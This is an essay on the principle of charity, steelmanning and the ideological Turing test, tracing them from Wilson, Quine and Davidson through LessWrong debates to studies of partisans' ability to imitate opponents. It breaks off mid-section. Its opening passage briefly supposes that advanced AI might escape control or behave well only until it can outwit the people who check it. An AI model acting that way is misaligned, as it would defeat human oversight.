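# The Principle of Charity, Steelmanning and the Ideological Turing Test in Debates on AI Alignment

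## What is the principle of charity, and where did it come from?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a public web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in 2009. Many of the arguments there concern AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. AI pessimists think advanced AI will probably escape human control with disastrous results, while AI optimists think people will probably keep it safe. An optimist may take the good behaviour of today's systems as a sign of how later systems will behave, but a pessimist expects that behaviour to break down once a system can outwit the people who check it. Both are arguing about machines nobody has built yet, so a lot depends on how well they interpret each other's arguments.

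Forum members recommend several practices for responding to opposing views. Argumentative charity means answering the most reasonable reading of what an opponent said. Steelmanning means building and answering a stronger argument than the opponent gave. It is the opposite of strawmanning, which is attacking a weaker or distorted version as if it were the real one. The ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, checks whether someone can state an opposing view so well that its holders accept the statement as one of their own.

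Finding out what someone means, finding the best argument for a conclusion, and treating an opponent decently are different tasks, but they all sound like "be fair to the other side", and people confuse them. A reply can be courteous and brilliant and still address an argument that nobody made. The word "charity" has been used for all three tasks at different times. It was first used for a narrow form of the first task, working out whom a speaker means by a name.

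### Wilson's Caesar and Quine's translator

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in a 1959 article on reference. He imagined a man called Charles who makes just five assertions containing the name "Caesar": that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was assassinated on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction) and was married to Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to pick the individual who makes the largest possible number of these assertions true. Julius Caesar, who often used the ablative absolute in his war memoirs, makes the first four true. Boadicea's actual husband, a British king called Prasutagus, makes only the last one true. So Charles means Julius Caesar and has a false belief about Caesar's marriage.

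Under Wilson's rule, Charles's remark about Boadicea remains false, because the interpreter could make it true only by making his other four statements false. The result also depends on how much Charles has said. If he had said only the sentence about Boadicea, the same rule would have picked out Prasutagus, and the sentence would have been true.

W. V. O. Quine adopted the principle in *Word and Object* (1960) and applied it to whole languages. He imagines a linguist who has to work out a language nobody has ever translated by guessing at meanings from what people say and when they say it. Many guesses will fit. Trudy Govier, in *A New Approach to Charity*, quotes Quine's advice for choosing among them. If a translation has speakers asserting startling falsehoods, the linguist should suspect a hidden difference of language, because beyond a certain point the other person's silliness "is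 less likely than bad translation". For example, a translation that has villagers agreeing at noon that it is night is probably wrong.

Quine thought that people do the same with speakers of their own language. They normally assume a neighbour means by a word what they would mean by it, and they drop that assumption for a word like "cool" or "square" when keeping it would make the neighbour sound absurd. Govier thinks Quine drew this parallel too quickly. Among people who share a language, the interpreter already knows what a smile means and what "dog" refers to, and often knows the speaker. Interpreting a neighbour differs from translating an unknown language by degrees, but the difference matters because the more interpreters know about a person from other sources, the less they need charity to guess what the person means.

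### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson turned Quine's advice into something much stronger. In Quine's hands charity looks like a good bet about translation. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that without it interpretation cannot begin. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before knowing what the sentence means.
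2. Two things together explain why the speaker holds it true: what the sentence means to him, and what he believes.
3. Someone who knew his beliefs could work out the meanings, and someone who knew the meanings could read off the beliefs. At the start the interpreter knows neither.
4. The way in is to hold belief steady. The interpreter supposes that the speaker is mostly right about the world, by the interpreter's own lights, and assigns meanings on that basis.
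5. An interpreter who refuses this supposition gets no theory of what the speaker means, and so has no grounds for calling the speaker wrong either.

Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* repeats an example from Davidson. Kurt, a German speaker, holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. An interpreter who assumes Kurt is not usually mistaken about the weather can conclude that the sentence means it is raining. If Kurt were as likely to be wrong about rain as right, his assent would not be evidence of what the sentence means.

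The same thing happens between friends. A ketch and a yawl are similar two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the small rear mast stands. Suppose a ketch sails by and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. He may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he saw the boat correctly and uses the word "yawl" differently from you. In fog, a mistake about the boat would presumably be the more plausible explanation. Davidson's rule allows for what he calls explicable error, meaning mistakes that the interpreter can account for.

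This is why he wrote that "charity is not an option". Charity in this sense does not require kindness. An interrogator who loathes his prisoner relies on it as much as a friend does, because both have to work out what the prisoner is saying. The position still has defenders, including Avramides (2025) in *Charity Goes Deep*.

Critics have found the principle of charity too strong. The philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett ranked versions of it from "do not assume a priori that people are irrational" up to "never interpret people as irrational". They accepted only the weaker versions, which allow an interpreter to call people irrational if there is an empirically justified account of what they are doing. One of their examples is Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is here and not here at the same moment. A translator who removed the contradiction would fail to take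 Hegel seriously, because the contradiction was his point. Critics also cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which ordinary people reasoned badly in predictable ways.

Davidson has a decent answer to this. The interpreter starts by assuming agreement and revises that assumption as evidence comes in, but can recognize an error only against a background of agreement. We can see that Hegel contradicted himself because we understand his words for "and" and "not". His answer leaves open how much evidence an interpreter should need before concluding that someone is mistaken, and I don't think the slogan about optimizing agreement settles that.

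The dispute matters less for arguments about AI than it may seem to. Two people who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone already agree about what computers are, what killing is and many other things. This agreement meets Davidson's condition, so each can think the other badly wrong about AI without violating it.

Richard Grandy pointed out another defect in a rule that simply counts true sentences in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man he sees is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party who really has a martini is out of sight, and he is a philosopher. Maximizing truth would mean interpreting Paul's sentence as a true statement about this second man, whom he has never seen. But Paul obviously meant the man in front of him and was wrong, and anyone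 in his position would have mistaken the water for a martini.

Grandy's replacement, the principle of humanity, is to assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as one's own are. In practice, interpreters attribute to the speaker the beliefs they would have had themselves in the speaker's place, including the mistakes. This is probably the most useful version of charity for reading an opponent, because it directs attention to what the opponent has seen and read.

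### The debating norm

Critical-thinking textbooks use the same name for a principle with a different purpose. Michael Scriven gave the classic statement in 1976, telling critics to make the best, rather than the worst, possible interpretation of the material. Even when the strict grammar of a passage would let a critic refute it, Scriven advised reinterpreting it slightly to fit what a sensible person would be more likely to have meant. His reasons were moral, because criticism should be fair, and practical, because the writer can easily fix a badly worded argument and the critic then has to start again.

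Lewiński points out that Scriven's advice is very different from Davidson's principle. Scriven's critic shares a language with the writer and understands most of the text before applying charity. A critic who ignores the advice may be unfair or waste everyone's time, but still knows what the words mean. Lewiński also thinks a critic should work out what an arguer has publicly committed himself to defend, whereas Davidson wanted to know what a speaker believes.

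The two principles also differ in scale. Davidson's concerns a speaker's beliefs as a whole, so an interpreter can follow it and still conclude that a particular argument is terrible, because thousands of the speaker's other beliefs are reasonable. Scriven's critic tries to give a single argument a favourable reading. Davidson's reasoning therefore doesn't justify improving an argument, and a debater who cites him for that purpose has confused the two principles. Ralph Johnson complained in 1981 that even Scriven's slight reformulations went too far. He wrote "This is not charity; it is welfare!" about the critic who puts flesh on a skeleton that someone else supplied.

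Stevens's *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* distinguishes two kinds of charity. In egocentric charity, an interpreter looks for the reading that makes an argument strong by the interpreter's own standards. In emic charity, the interpreter looks for the reading that shows why the argument looks strong to the arguer. Egocentric charity tends to replace the arguer's reasons with the interpreter's. Emic charity keeps the arguer's reasons, but an interpreter can practise it as an anthropologist might, without considering whether the reasons are good. Stevens recommends combining the two, for example by first working out the arguer's point of view and then looking for what in it could count as a reason for oneself. That seems right, and the order matters because an interpreter who starts by asking what would persuade them may never find out what persuaded the arguer.

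Charity can also be unfair to third parties. In one of Lewiński's examples, a student insists that the weekend was not so bad because "some of us" got tickets to a sold-out concert, and a friend challenges this. "Some" ordinarily suggests at least three people, though in logic it can mean one. An onlooker who accepts the logical reading rescues the student but makes the friend's natural objection look like a straw man. Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity and would restrict the principle to cases of real interpretive doubt. The situation is not rare on forums, where most readers are onlookers.

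### Four readings and a procedure

Suppose a critic accepts the norm anyway. What counts as the best reading? Philosophers since Quine have offered at least four answers:

- the speaker uses words in the ordinary way;
- the speaker makes true statements;
- the speaker makes valid arguments;
- the speaker says something interesting.

Interpreting a statement so that it is true and interpreting it so that it makes a good argument can lead to different readings of the same sentence. Another of Lewiński's examples is "Don't trust him, he's a liar." A critic who wants the statement to be true can take "liar" to mean someone who has lied at least once. That fits nearly everybody, so it is a poor reason for distrusting anyone in particular. A critic who wants a good argument will take "liar" to mean a habitual liar. The premise then supports the conclusion, but the speaker has made a serious accusation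 that may well be false. The principle of charity doesn't settle which reading to choose, though the speaker can usually say which one they meant.

In *The Dialectical Principle of Charity*, Pruś and Sikora (2023) mainly propose asking speakers what they mean. They think Davidson's form of the principle has serious problems. One is that interpreters take their own view as true, which leaves less room to set beliefs against each other. Their four-step revision follows a sixteenth-century rule by Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits. In the translation printed in Holy Cross Magazine's *Suppose We All Presupposed?*, a good Christian should be readier to put a good interpretation on a neighbour's statement than to condemn it. A Christian who cannot do so should ask how the neighbour means it, correct the neighbour with love if the meaning is wrong, and look for other suitable means if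 correction is not enough.

Pruś and Sikora have since built a debate format on the principle, and Ignatianum's *Cracovian Debate* (2025) gives the rules. One team presents a single argument. The other team paraphrases it, and the presenters then clarify, modify or withdraw it. The opponents may criticise the argument only after this step, and the presenters then answer the criticism, improve the argument or give it up. The debate has no winner. Speakers and audience fill in a questionnaire before and after, and the result is the percentage of them who report having learned something significant.

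Leflar (2026) took part in a Cracovian-style debate and liked the close attention to one argument at a time, but doubted that gains reported on the spot would last (*Commentary on Cracovian-style debate*). Pruś himself had noticed that American, British and Canadian students resisted the format more than European students. The score is also a poor test of the principle behind it, since a listener can learn something significant from a debate even when the speakers misread each other throughout.

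The procedure is a better way to find out what someone means than guessing, but it takes time and needs a speaker who is present and willing to answer. Stevens notes that nobody can query every argument, so the interpreter still has to notice when a first reading might be unfair.

A subtler problem is that people accept improved versions of their arguments. Lewiński imagines an arguer who makes a vague argument, hears a bystander offer a much better version and replies that this is what he was trying to say all along. His reply commits him to defending the better version, but it is weak evidence that he meant it originally. *Dialectic, Argumentation and the Principle of Charity* (Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez, 2025) defends Davidson's principle as a necessary condition of meaningful disagreement. It proposes adding to Pruś and Sikora's procedure a way of tracking how sentences and the claims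 behind them change during an exchange. Such a record would at least preserve the arguer's first version alongside the one he adopted.

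## Why did LessWrong adopt steelmanning, and why did some leading writers turn against it?

Scriven wanted critics to repair an argument slightly, so that it fitted what a sensible person would have meant, but some early writers around LessWrong wanted them to repair it as far as they could. In 2008 Steven Kaas wrote on his blog, Black Belt Bayesian, that people who want to be on the right side of disputes will refute their opponents' arguments, while people who want the truth will repair those arguments before answering them. He compared this to having to fight the worst thing anyone could build from the corpse of a monster already beaten.

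The reasoning is that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose a colleague objects that your project will run over budget, but she has added up the figures wrongly. You can win the exchange by pointing out the mistake, but you have to add up the figures again yourself to find out whether you can afford the project.

The essayist Paul Graham had ranked ways of disagreeing in seven levels, from name-calling up to refuting an author's central point. Luke Muehlhauser's *Better Disagreement* (2011) added Kaas's method as an eighth level, above the rest. His example was Wielenberg, an atheist who tried to fix Richard Dawkins's main argument for atheism and then showed that even the fixed version fails.

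Muehlhauser mentioned in a footnote that people sometimes called the improved argument a "steel man", so the term was already in use. The earliest use in Word Spy's dictionary entry *steel man* is a 2003 joke on a sceptics' forum about a straw man so big and strong that he would soon turn into a steel one. In December 2012 the blogger Chana Messinger wrote about "steelmanning" as an art and gave it a moral purpose. In a passage that Zhurnaly quotes, she said it makes people more charitable, because they have to assume for a moment that an opponent they dislike might have something to teach them.

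Scott Alexander, who had written for LessWrong, took "charity over absurdity" as the ethos of his own blog, Slate Star Codex. He used "absurdity" to mean the habit of dismissing a view as too stupid to consider, and "charity" to mean assuming that if you can't see how anyone could believe something, the failure is probably in your understanding rather than their reasoning. This is close to Quine's warning about bad translation. Alexander's advice is to find out why a person holds a view, while Kaas's is to rebuild the argument regardless of what its author had in mind.

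### Stronger by whose standards?

Ozy Brennan, who writes the blog Thing of Things, published *Against Steelmanning* in 2016. LessWrong's entry on steelmanning links to it just below the definition. Brennan objects that people who steelman an argument have to judge which version is strongest, and they judge by what they already believe.

Brennan's example used a Marxist and a liberal, and an invented case of the same kind shows the problem. A Marxist says that factory owners exploit workers simply by owning the factory. A liberal trying to improve this argument sees nothing wrong with private ownership, so he replaces that part with the claim that some employers are powerful enough to hold wages down. The new argument may well be sound, but the Marxist would object to the ownership even if wages were high. The liberal has built a liberal argument and learned nothing about Marxism. This is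 what Stevens calls egocentric charity.

A Washington Post editor asked the economics blogger Noah Smith to steelman Donald Trump's economic proposals. He declined, and explained why in *Against steelmanning* on his blog Noahpinion, using the example of mass deportation, which he opposes. The best case he could honestly make might be that deportation would create political room for more legal immigration. But most supporters of mass deportation don't want more legal immigration, so they would suspect him of hiding their good arguments and deliberately presenting a weak one. He could avoid this by pleading their case as a lawyer would, but then he would be arguing for things he thinks are false.

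Differences in values provide an especially clear example of the mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning* described someone who favours policy X because it serves value A, while their opponent favours policy Y because it serves value B. The first person cares little about B, so they steelman Y by arguing that it also serves A, and then easily show that X serves A better. The "improved" argument is easier to beat than the original, and the person who built it may not notice.

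Econlib's *Strawmen, Steelmen, and Bad Faith* adds a concern about motives. If someone gives a poor argument for raising the minimum wage and a critic offers him a better one, the critic is assuming that he wanted the increase regardless of the reasons. He might have changed his mind once his own argument failed, or he may accept the new one because it supports what he always wanted to believe, and the critic can't tell which.

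### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky object

Yudkowsky commented on Brennan's essay in August 2016, and Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) collected that comment with later ones. Yudkowsky thought the proper use of steelmanning was to protect yourself when you had met only a garbled version of an idea. Someone who has heard about quantum mechanics only from the New Age author Deepak Chopra should wonder what a competent physicist would say before rejecting it. The same goes for someone who has read only a newspaper's case for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. But using the technique on the person in front of you suggests you think they are as hapless as the newspaper. With someone you respect, he said, you should try to pass their ideological Turing test.

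A reader had raised the complaint about condescension in 2011, when Muehlhauser's post appeared. The reader compared offering someone a steelman to telling an opponent before a fight that his champion's sword is a little wimpy, then offering the champion a bazooka. The opponent has no reason to trust the bazooka and some reason to feel insulted. The reader advised keeping steelmen to oneself, at least at first.

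Yudkowsky did allow two ways of offering a steelman aloud. You can name a nearby claim that would be plausible on your own assumptions, so the other person learns what those assumptions are. Or, if you believe the improved argument, you can accept the conclusion on that basis and ask whether that is enough to move on. He added that you must then be ready to hear that it isn't, because the exact argument matters for what comes later.

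Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views" and that he found it unsatisfying to engage with them. He tried instead to understand the most important premises behind people's most important decisions. Karnofsky is the best judge of whether a steelmanned version resembles his views, though an author may also dislike an improved argument because it exposes a weakness in the original.

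The philosopher Peter Boghossian runs an exercise in which two opponents each write down the best reason for their position and then guess what the other wrote. According to a commenter on *Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning*, the guess is usually wrong. Boghossian then asks whether the guess is at least better than the real reason, and the commenter couldn't remember anyone saying yes. This is one person's recollection. It is decent evidence that people guess badly, but weaker evidence that their guesses are bad arguments, because the participants were comparing the guesses with their own reasons.

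Yudkowsky objected more bluntly in a private Facebook thread in February 2017, writing that he and Karnofsky were both on record as saying that steelmanning people is bad. He thought that a steelman usually turns out weaker than the argument the person actually has, and that if the person has no good argument, it is false to pretend otherwise. He said anyone who wants better arguments should look for them without involving the other person. The term had already spread well beyond the forum, and four months later The Atlantic ran an essay by Conor Friedersdorf recommending steelmanning as the highest form of disagreement.

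### Bensinger's case against "charity"

Bensinger thinks steelmanning is occasionally useful. He thinks "charity" is worse, because steelmanners at least admit they are changing the argument. People who say they are being charitable may be looking for the speaker's real view, improving it, or doing some of both, and a listener can't tell which.

What someone believes is a question of fact. Bensinger says that charity encourages people to treat it like a game in which every player deserves a fair number of points, so that a more credible reading seems owed to the speaker. A reader who does this will overlook real mistakes, and will be puzzled later when the speaker acts on the belief he actually holds. In place of the single word, Bensinger offers a list of good norms:

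- keep discussions civil and chill;
- be wary of the bias towards strawmanning other people;
- try to pass their ideological Turing test;
- use steelmen to think outside the box.

His bad norms are treating all of these as the same thing, and deluding yourself about how good other people's arguments are.

Bensinger had also thought about why the muddle over "charity" lasts. Among intellectuals, "you're being uncharitable" gets less pushback than "you're being a jerk", even when the speaker means the second. The word also lets people drop a false view without embarrassment, by saying that they meant the more reasonable one all along. This made Bensinger hesitate to abandon the word in 2019, but he later decided that it was simply a bad one. The same ambiguity lets a debater dismiss any argument that makes his position sound absurd, since a fair critic would supposedly never have found an absurdity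 there.

One reader under Bensinger's post asked for examples of this causing harm in practice, because in his experience people used "charity" only as a warning against being unfair. Another described an argument-mapping website whose moderators took the principle of charity to mean that people are basically good. They therefore banned cynical arguments, which ruled out some debates about corruption. In *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*, a LessWrong thread, a commenter preferred the phrase "charitable reading" because replying "let's pretend you never said that" to a vile remark might count as charity but is plainly not a reading of the remark. These anecdotes don't show how common the trouble is, but they do show people using one word for kindness, optimism about human nature and accurate interpretation.

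### The iron man

A bad steelman can harm the person whose argument is rebuilt, but the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), worry more about that person's critics. They call an argument made stronger than the original an "iron man" and hold that building one is sometimes a fallacy.

Their main case is an interview on the American television programme 60 Minutes in January 2012. Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a leading Republican in the House of Representatives, how his party could oppose all tax rises and claim Ronald Reagan as its inspiration when Reagan had raised taxes during a recession. Cantor denied that Reagan had done so, and his spokesman interrupted to say that Stahl had her facts wrong, though she was right. A blogger, Jim Hoft, then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70 percent to 28 percent under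 Reagan, so that the cuts outweighed the rises.

That is a much better claim than Cantor's, but it answers a question Stahl hadn't asked. Hoft presented it as Cantor's position and accused Stahl of dishonesty for attacking it. Anyone who accepted Hoft's version would conclude that Stahl had misrepresented Cantor, when she had caught Cantor in a plain error. In Lewiński's example of the concert tickets, an onlooker likewise helps one speaker in a way that harms another.

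Aikin and Casey give four conditions, any of which can make strengthening an argument a fallacy:

1. The argument is clearly unlikely to be relevant or successful even after the repair.
2. Repairing and answering it would take more time than there is, and other issues clearly matter more.
3. Answering this speaker in these circumstances will encourage more badly formed arguments.
4. The repaired version makes earlier critics look as if they attacked a straw man.

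The first two objections are about whether the work is worth doing. The third explains the paper's title, since people who post to get attention will post more if they get a thoughtful reply. This objection is also easy to abuse, because almost anyone can call an opponent a troll. The fourth is serious even when there is plenty of time and the speaker is sincere, because it concerns telling the audience something false about who said what.

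Aikin and Casey don't reject all steelmanning. One of their examples concerns the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose the principles of a just society without knowing their own place in it. A student says this seems impossible, because people who know nothing about themselves can't know what they will want. The professor turns this into the objection that Rawls ignores how social relations make us who we are. The student probably didn't mean that, but the professor has shown him how to contribute something better without putting anyone else at a disadvantage.

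### Davis's colleague

The best defence of Kaas's advice is Zack Davis's *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Davis usually cares more about the world than about other people's models of it. If someone makes a flawed criticism of his ideas, he wants to fix the criticism, because the improved version might reveal a real problem with his ideas. He would learn nothing if he only rebutted the original. He would also be glad for others to fix his own criticisms in the same way.

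Davis compares this with programming. When a colleague suggests a change to his code, he often accepts it after modifying it. Programmers do this so routinely that they have no special name for it. Yudkowsky advises people to think up better arguments without dragging the other person in. This seems bizarre to Davis, because two people who know different things can improve each other's suggestions in ways that neither would manage alone.

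The analogy is good, and it also shows what steelmanning in conversation often lacks. Programmers can run the code to see whether a change improves it, and they usually agree on what the program is for. They also tend to keep a record of who changed what, so nobody mistakes the revised suggestion for the colleague's original. An argument between a Marxist and a liberal may have none of these advantages. Davis concedes that some people who think they are steelmanning produce worse arguments than the ones they started with, and he recommends the ideological Turing test to them.

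In a later review of his own post, Davis wrote that the community's wisdom in 2008 was that you should fix your opponents' arguments if you want the truth. By 2017, he said, the wisdom was that doing so is bad, and the reason given was that "Eliezer and Holden" had said so. He called this a complete inversion and asked why nobody had noticed.

The turn against steelmanning was real but limited. Yudkowsky's 2017 message opened by citing himself and Karnofsky, which is a poor way to argue, but he went on to give reasons, and he had given more the year before. He and Bensinger objected to steelmanning someone in the middle of a conversation, but neither told people to stop looking for better arguments. Readers of Muehlhauser's post had raised the same objection in 2011, when the word was new. One person who replied to Davis suggested that steelmanning suits positions better than it suits people.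 Kaas's advice holds up quite well if read as advice about positions.

### In private, and over free will

JP Addison made a similar division in 2023. He wants to steal good ideas from people he disagrees with, but they often explain those ideas in ways that don't suit him. Suppose he dislikes dogs, and a friend notices that he is sad and tells him to get one. The friend talks mostly about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't appeal to him, but also mentions that a dog makes the house feel less empty. That makes him realise he should get a cat. He would have missed this if he had concentrated on the friend's main point.

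Addison accepts Brennan's premise that "strongest" means strongest by the improver's standards, and thinks this is harmless as long as the improver says so. He likens a steelman to fan fiction about someone else's idea. In a live conversation he would mostly try to understand the other person, and steelman afterwards. A commenter asked why anyone should spend time building a stronger version instead of looking one up. Looking one up seems right for an old dispute with a large literature, but it helps less when the argument is new and nobody has written a good version yet.

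Waiting until afterwards can also waste time. A commenter on Bensinger's post recalled arguing about free will with a religious person for more than an hour. The commenter defended compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. At the end, the other person said that this had to be right in some sense, since humans have free will and God knows the future perfectly. The other person had been objecting to the wording, which they found dangerously misleading. The commenter thought that if the other person had offered this religious version at the start, the two could have spent the hour on their real disagreements, even though the commenter wouldn't have accepted every detail of it.

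This is a good case for saying a steelman aloud. Yudkowsky's first exception also covers it, because the religious person would have been stating the nearest claim that was plausible on their own assumptions. The steelman would have worked because the commenter was there to say which parts he accepted.

### Whose argument is it?

Most of the objections are strongest when someone improves an opponent's argument and presents the result as the opponent's own. The liberal who says "what Marxists really mean is that wages are too low" misinforms his readers about Marxists. Hoft did the same with Cantor, and Stahl suffered for it. Karnofsky's complaint and Bensinger's worry about questions of fact apply fully here. Davis's defence doesn't address them, because a programmer who edits a colleague's suggestion doesn't claim that the colleague wrote the edit.

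Much of this problem goes away if the improver labels the argument as his own. Hoft could have written that Cantor was wrong about the tax rises but that taxes still fell overall under Reagan. Readers would have learned something true about Reagan, and Stahl's question would have remained valid. A professor writing for The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, asks students in exams to write up both sides of a case. Nobody mistakes a student's argument for a litigant's, so the exercise can't misrepresent anyone.

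A label doesn't entirely remove Brennan's problem. The liberal who looks for the best case against private ownership still starts from liberal assumptions, and is likely to miss whatever would challenge them. Checking with the other person doesn't always help either. *Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning* describes months of emails in which another forum member kept proposing improved versions of the writer's argument, and the writer had to correct each one. We have only the writer's account, and the other man never said he was steelmanning. Still, someone could plausibly ask for confirmation every time and never address the original argument.

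Whether steelmanning is condescending depends a good deal on the order of the critic's steps. One of Muehlhauser's readers said that good academic philosophers first show why the argument as written fails, then suggest a repair, and then respond to the repaired version. The author gets an answer to what he wrote before anyone offers him a stronger argument. Another reader doubted that the last step was worth stating if the critic could defeat the repaired version too, since "a dead steel man is as dead as a dead straw man". But a critic who can't defeat it ought to say so, because he has found a reason to change his mind.

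Even an honest and successful steelman can lose something that matters, and Yudkowsky allows for this in his second exception. For example, one AI pessimist might expect disaster because training will give AI systems the wrong goals, and another because competing companies will skip their safety checks. An optimist who finds only the second argument convincing might accept the first pessimist's conclusion and suggest moving on. The optimist and the first pessimist would then agree that the danger is real but disagree about almost everything to do next, because slowing the competition does not by itself show how to train a system with the right goals.

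## Is the ideological Turing test a better check on understanding?

The liberal who rebuilt a Marxist's argument in liberal terms had nobody to tell him he had got it wrong. In an ideological Turing test, the judges are people who hold the view. Bensinger prefers the test to steelmanning, while Davis thinks few situations call for the test. How well it checks understanding depends on what the judges can detect, and several groups of researchers have tried to find out.

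### Caplan's bet

The economist Paul Krugman, a liberal, said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. He said that conservatives, when asked what liberals want, answer that liberals want everybody to ride trains because trains make people more open to collectivism. Caplan, a libertarian, thought Krugman was congratulating himself but had described something measurable. He based his own test on Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer. The computer passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

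Caplan set out his version in a post for Econlib (2011). He would enter a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers asking the questions. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He expected to win because economics students have to learn Krugman's views to get their degrees, whereas Krugman would have had to learn libertarian views in his spare time.

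Caplan's voters belong to the side the impostor is imitating. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* uses "outside observers" as judges, which could make the test much easier. If liberals share a mistaken picture of conservatives, a liberal who acts out that picture will fool other liberals. One of Caplan's readers made this point within a day. Another complained that Caplan had cut the words "In my experience" from the start of Krugman's claim, which made it sound bolder than it was.

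### Rapoport's rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also makes the opponent the judge, but without any disguise. In his book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) he adapted a set of rules from Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reprints them, and they come to this:

1. Restate the other person's position so well that they thank you and wish they had put it that way.
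2. List the points on which you agree, especially the less obvious ones.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then start criticising.

Dennett's reason for the rules, in the extract from the book printed as *Seven Tools for Thinking*, is that the excitement of attacking a view tempts critics to read it uncharitably, which gives them easy targets that are usually irrelevant to the real dispute. He also thinks an opponent who has heard a fair restatement will listen better to the criticism. The second and third rules mostly serve that purpose. They help critics treat an opponent decently, but only the first rule checks whether they have understood the opponent's view.

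The first rule has an advantage over Caplan's chat room because the person whose view is being restated judges the restatement. Karnofsky could say that a restatement didn't resemble what he thought, while a panel of voters could say only whether it sounded like something from his side.

As Dennett words the first rule, however, a critic can satisfy it with a steelman, because people may wish they had put it that way when the critic has improved their argument. Lewiński's vague arguer, for example, would have warmly thanked the bystander who improved his. A stricter test would be whether the restatement gives the reasons the person had before hearing it.

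### Sounding the part

Bloggers tried Caplan's test within days by writing posts from the other side's point of view. A reader of a follow-up post at Econlib (2011) objected that these weren't Turing tests, because the writers had signed them and everyone roughly knew their politics.

One of these writers, a libertarian, tried to argue as a liberal, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he wrote that this was partly because readers knew he was a libertarian and were on guard. He also thought he had used too little aggressive rhetoric. If so, he may have got the liberal arguments right but the tone wrong.

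The novelist Ken MacLeod seems to have had the opposite experience. One of Caplan's readers described him as an avowed Trotskyist whose libertarian characters argue so convincingly that a libertarian society has twice given his books its annual award. MacLeod doesn't hide his politics, so the society was presumably rewarding the arguments and didn't mistake him for a libertarian.

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, by Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols in Experimental History, opens with the story of Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs who talked his way into the Ku Klux Klan by telephone in 1978. A white colleague stood in for him at meetings, and the local chapter eventually wanted to put him in charge. Stallworth knew how Klansmen talked and what they wanted to hear. He may also have understood how they came to their beliefs, but he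 could have passed as one of them without that understanding.

### Hawks, doves and partisans

In 1972, almost forty years before Caplan named the test, Dawes, Singer and Lemons ran an experiment of this kind. Caplan found the experiment in a book by Clark McCauley and wrote about it in Econlib (2013). The researchers asked students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. A second group of hawks then judged the hawk statements, and a second group of doves judged the dove statements.

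Hawks rejected 16 of the doves' 40 imitations as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of 40 statements by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the hawks' 40 imitations and 8 of 40 statements by fellow doves. Both sides rejected more imitations than genuine statements, but for doves the difference was only one statement. Counting only the 16 rejected imitations, without the 11 rejected genuine statements, would make the doves seem much worse at imitating hawks than they were.

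Dawes and his colleagues had two explanations for the exaggeration. People may find it harder to take in signs that an opponent is moderate, or they may exaggerate a view to make it easier to dismiss. Caplan pointed out that a well-designed test removes the temptation to exaggerate, because the impostor gains by being accurate.

In 2019, Mastroianni and colleagues recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online and asked each to write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a DEMOCRAT because" or "I'm a REPUBLICAN because". They assigned the prompts at random, so about half the writers had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for telling the real ones from the fakes.

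The readers did no better than chance, and neither Democrats nor Republicans could pick out the fake members of their own party. Readers were no better at judging their own side than the other, which suggests that Caplan's choice of judges made little difference here. Strong partisans wrote fakes as convincing as those of moderates.

This result may mean that each party understands the other about as well as it understands itself, or only that the test was easy. A test that nearly everyone passes can't show who understands more. One reader objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and asked how a paragraph is so different when nobody can question the writer. A statistical model, however, told real statements from fakes about 70% of the time, so the impostors had left traces that human readers missed. Those traces may not have been mistakes about the other party's reasons. Another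 reader, for example, recognized a genuine statement because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote.

The result may also depend on the subject. Mastroianni and colleagues mention a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Barack Obama's health-care law. They suggest that the difference might be due to the choice of issue, or to Yeomans asking for lists of arguments instead of whole statements.

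### Vegans, vaccines and Brexit

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) also collected separate reasons, and their impostors did fairly well. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of the British controversies over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer imagined chatting with someone from their own side and gave three reasons that person might offer, then did the same for the other side, which produced 1,200 reasons on each topic.

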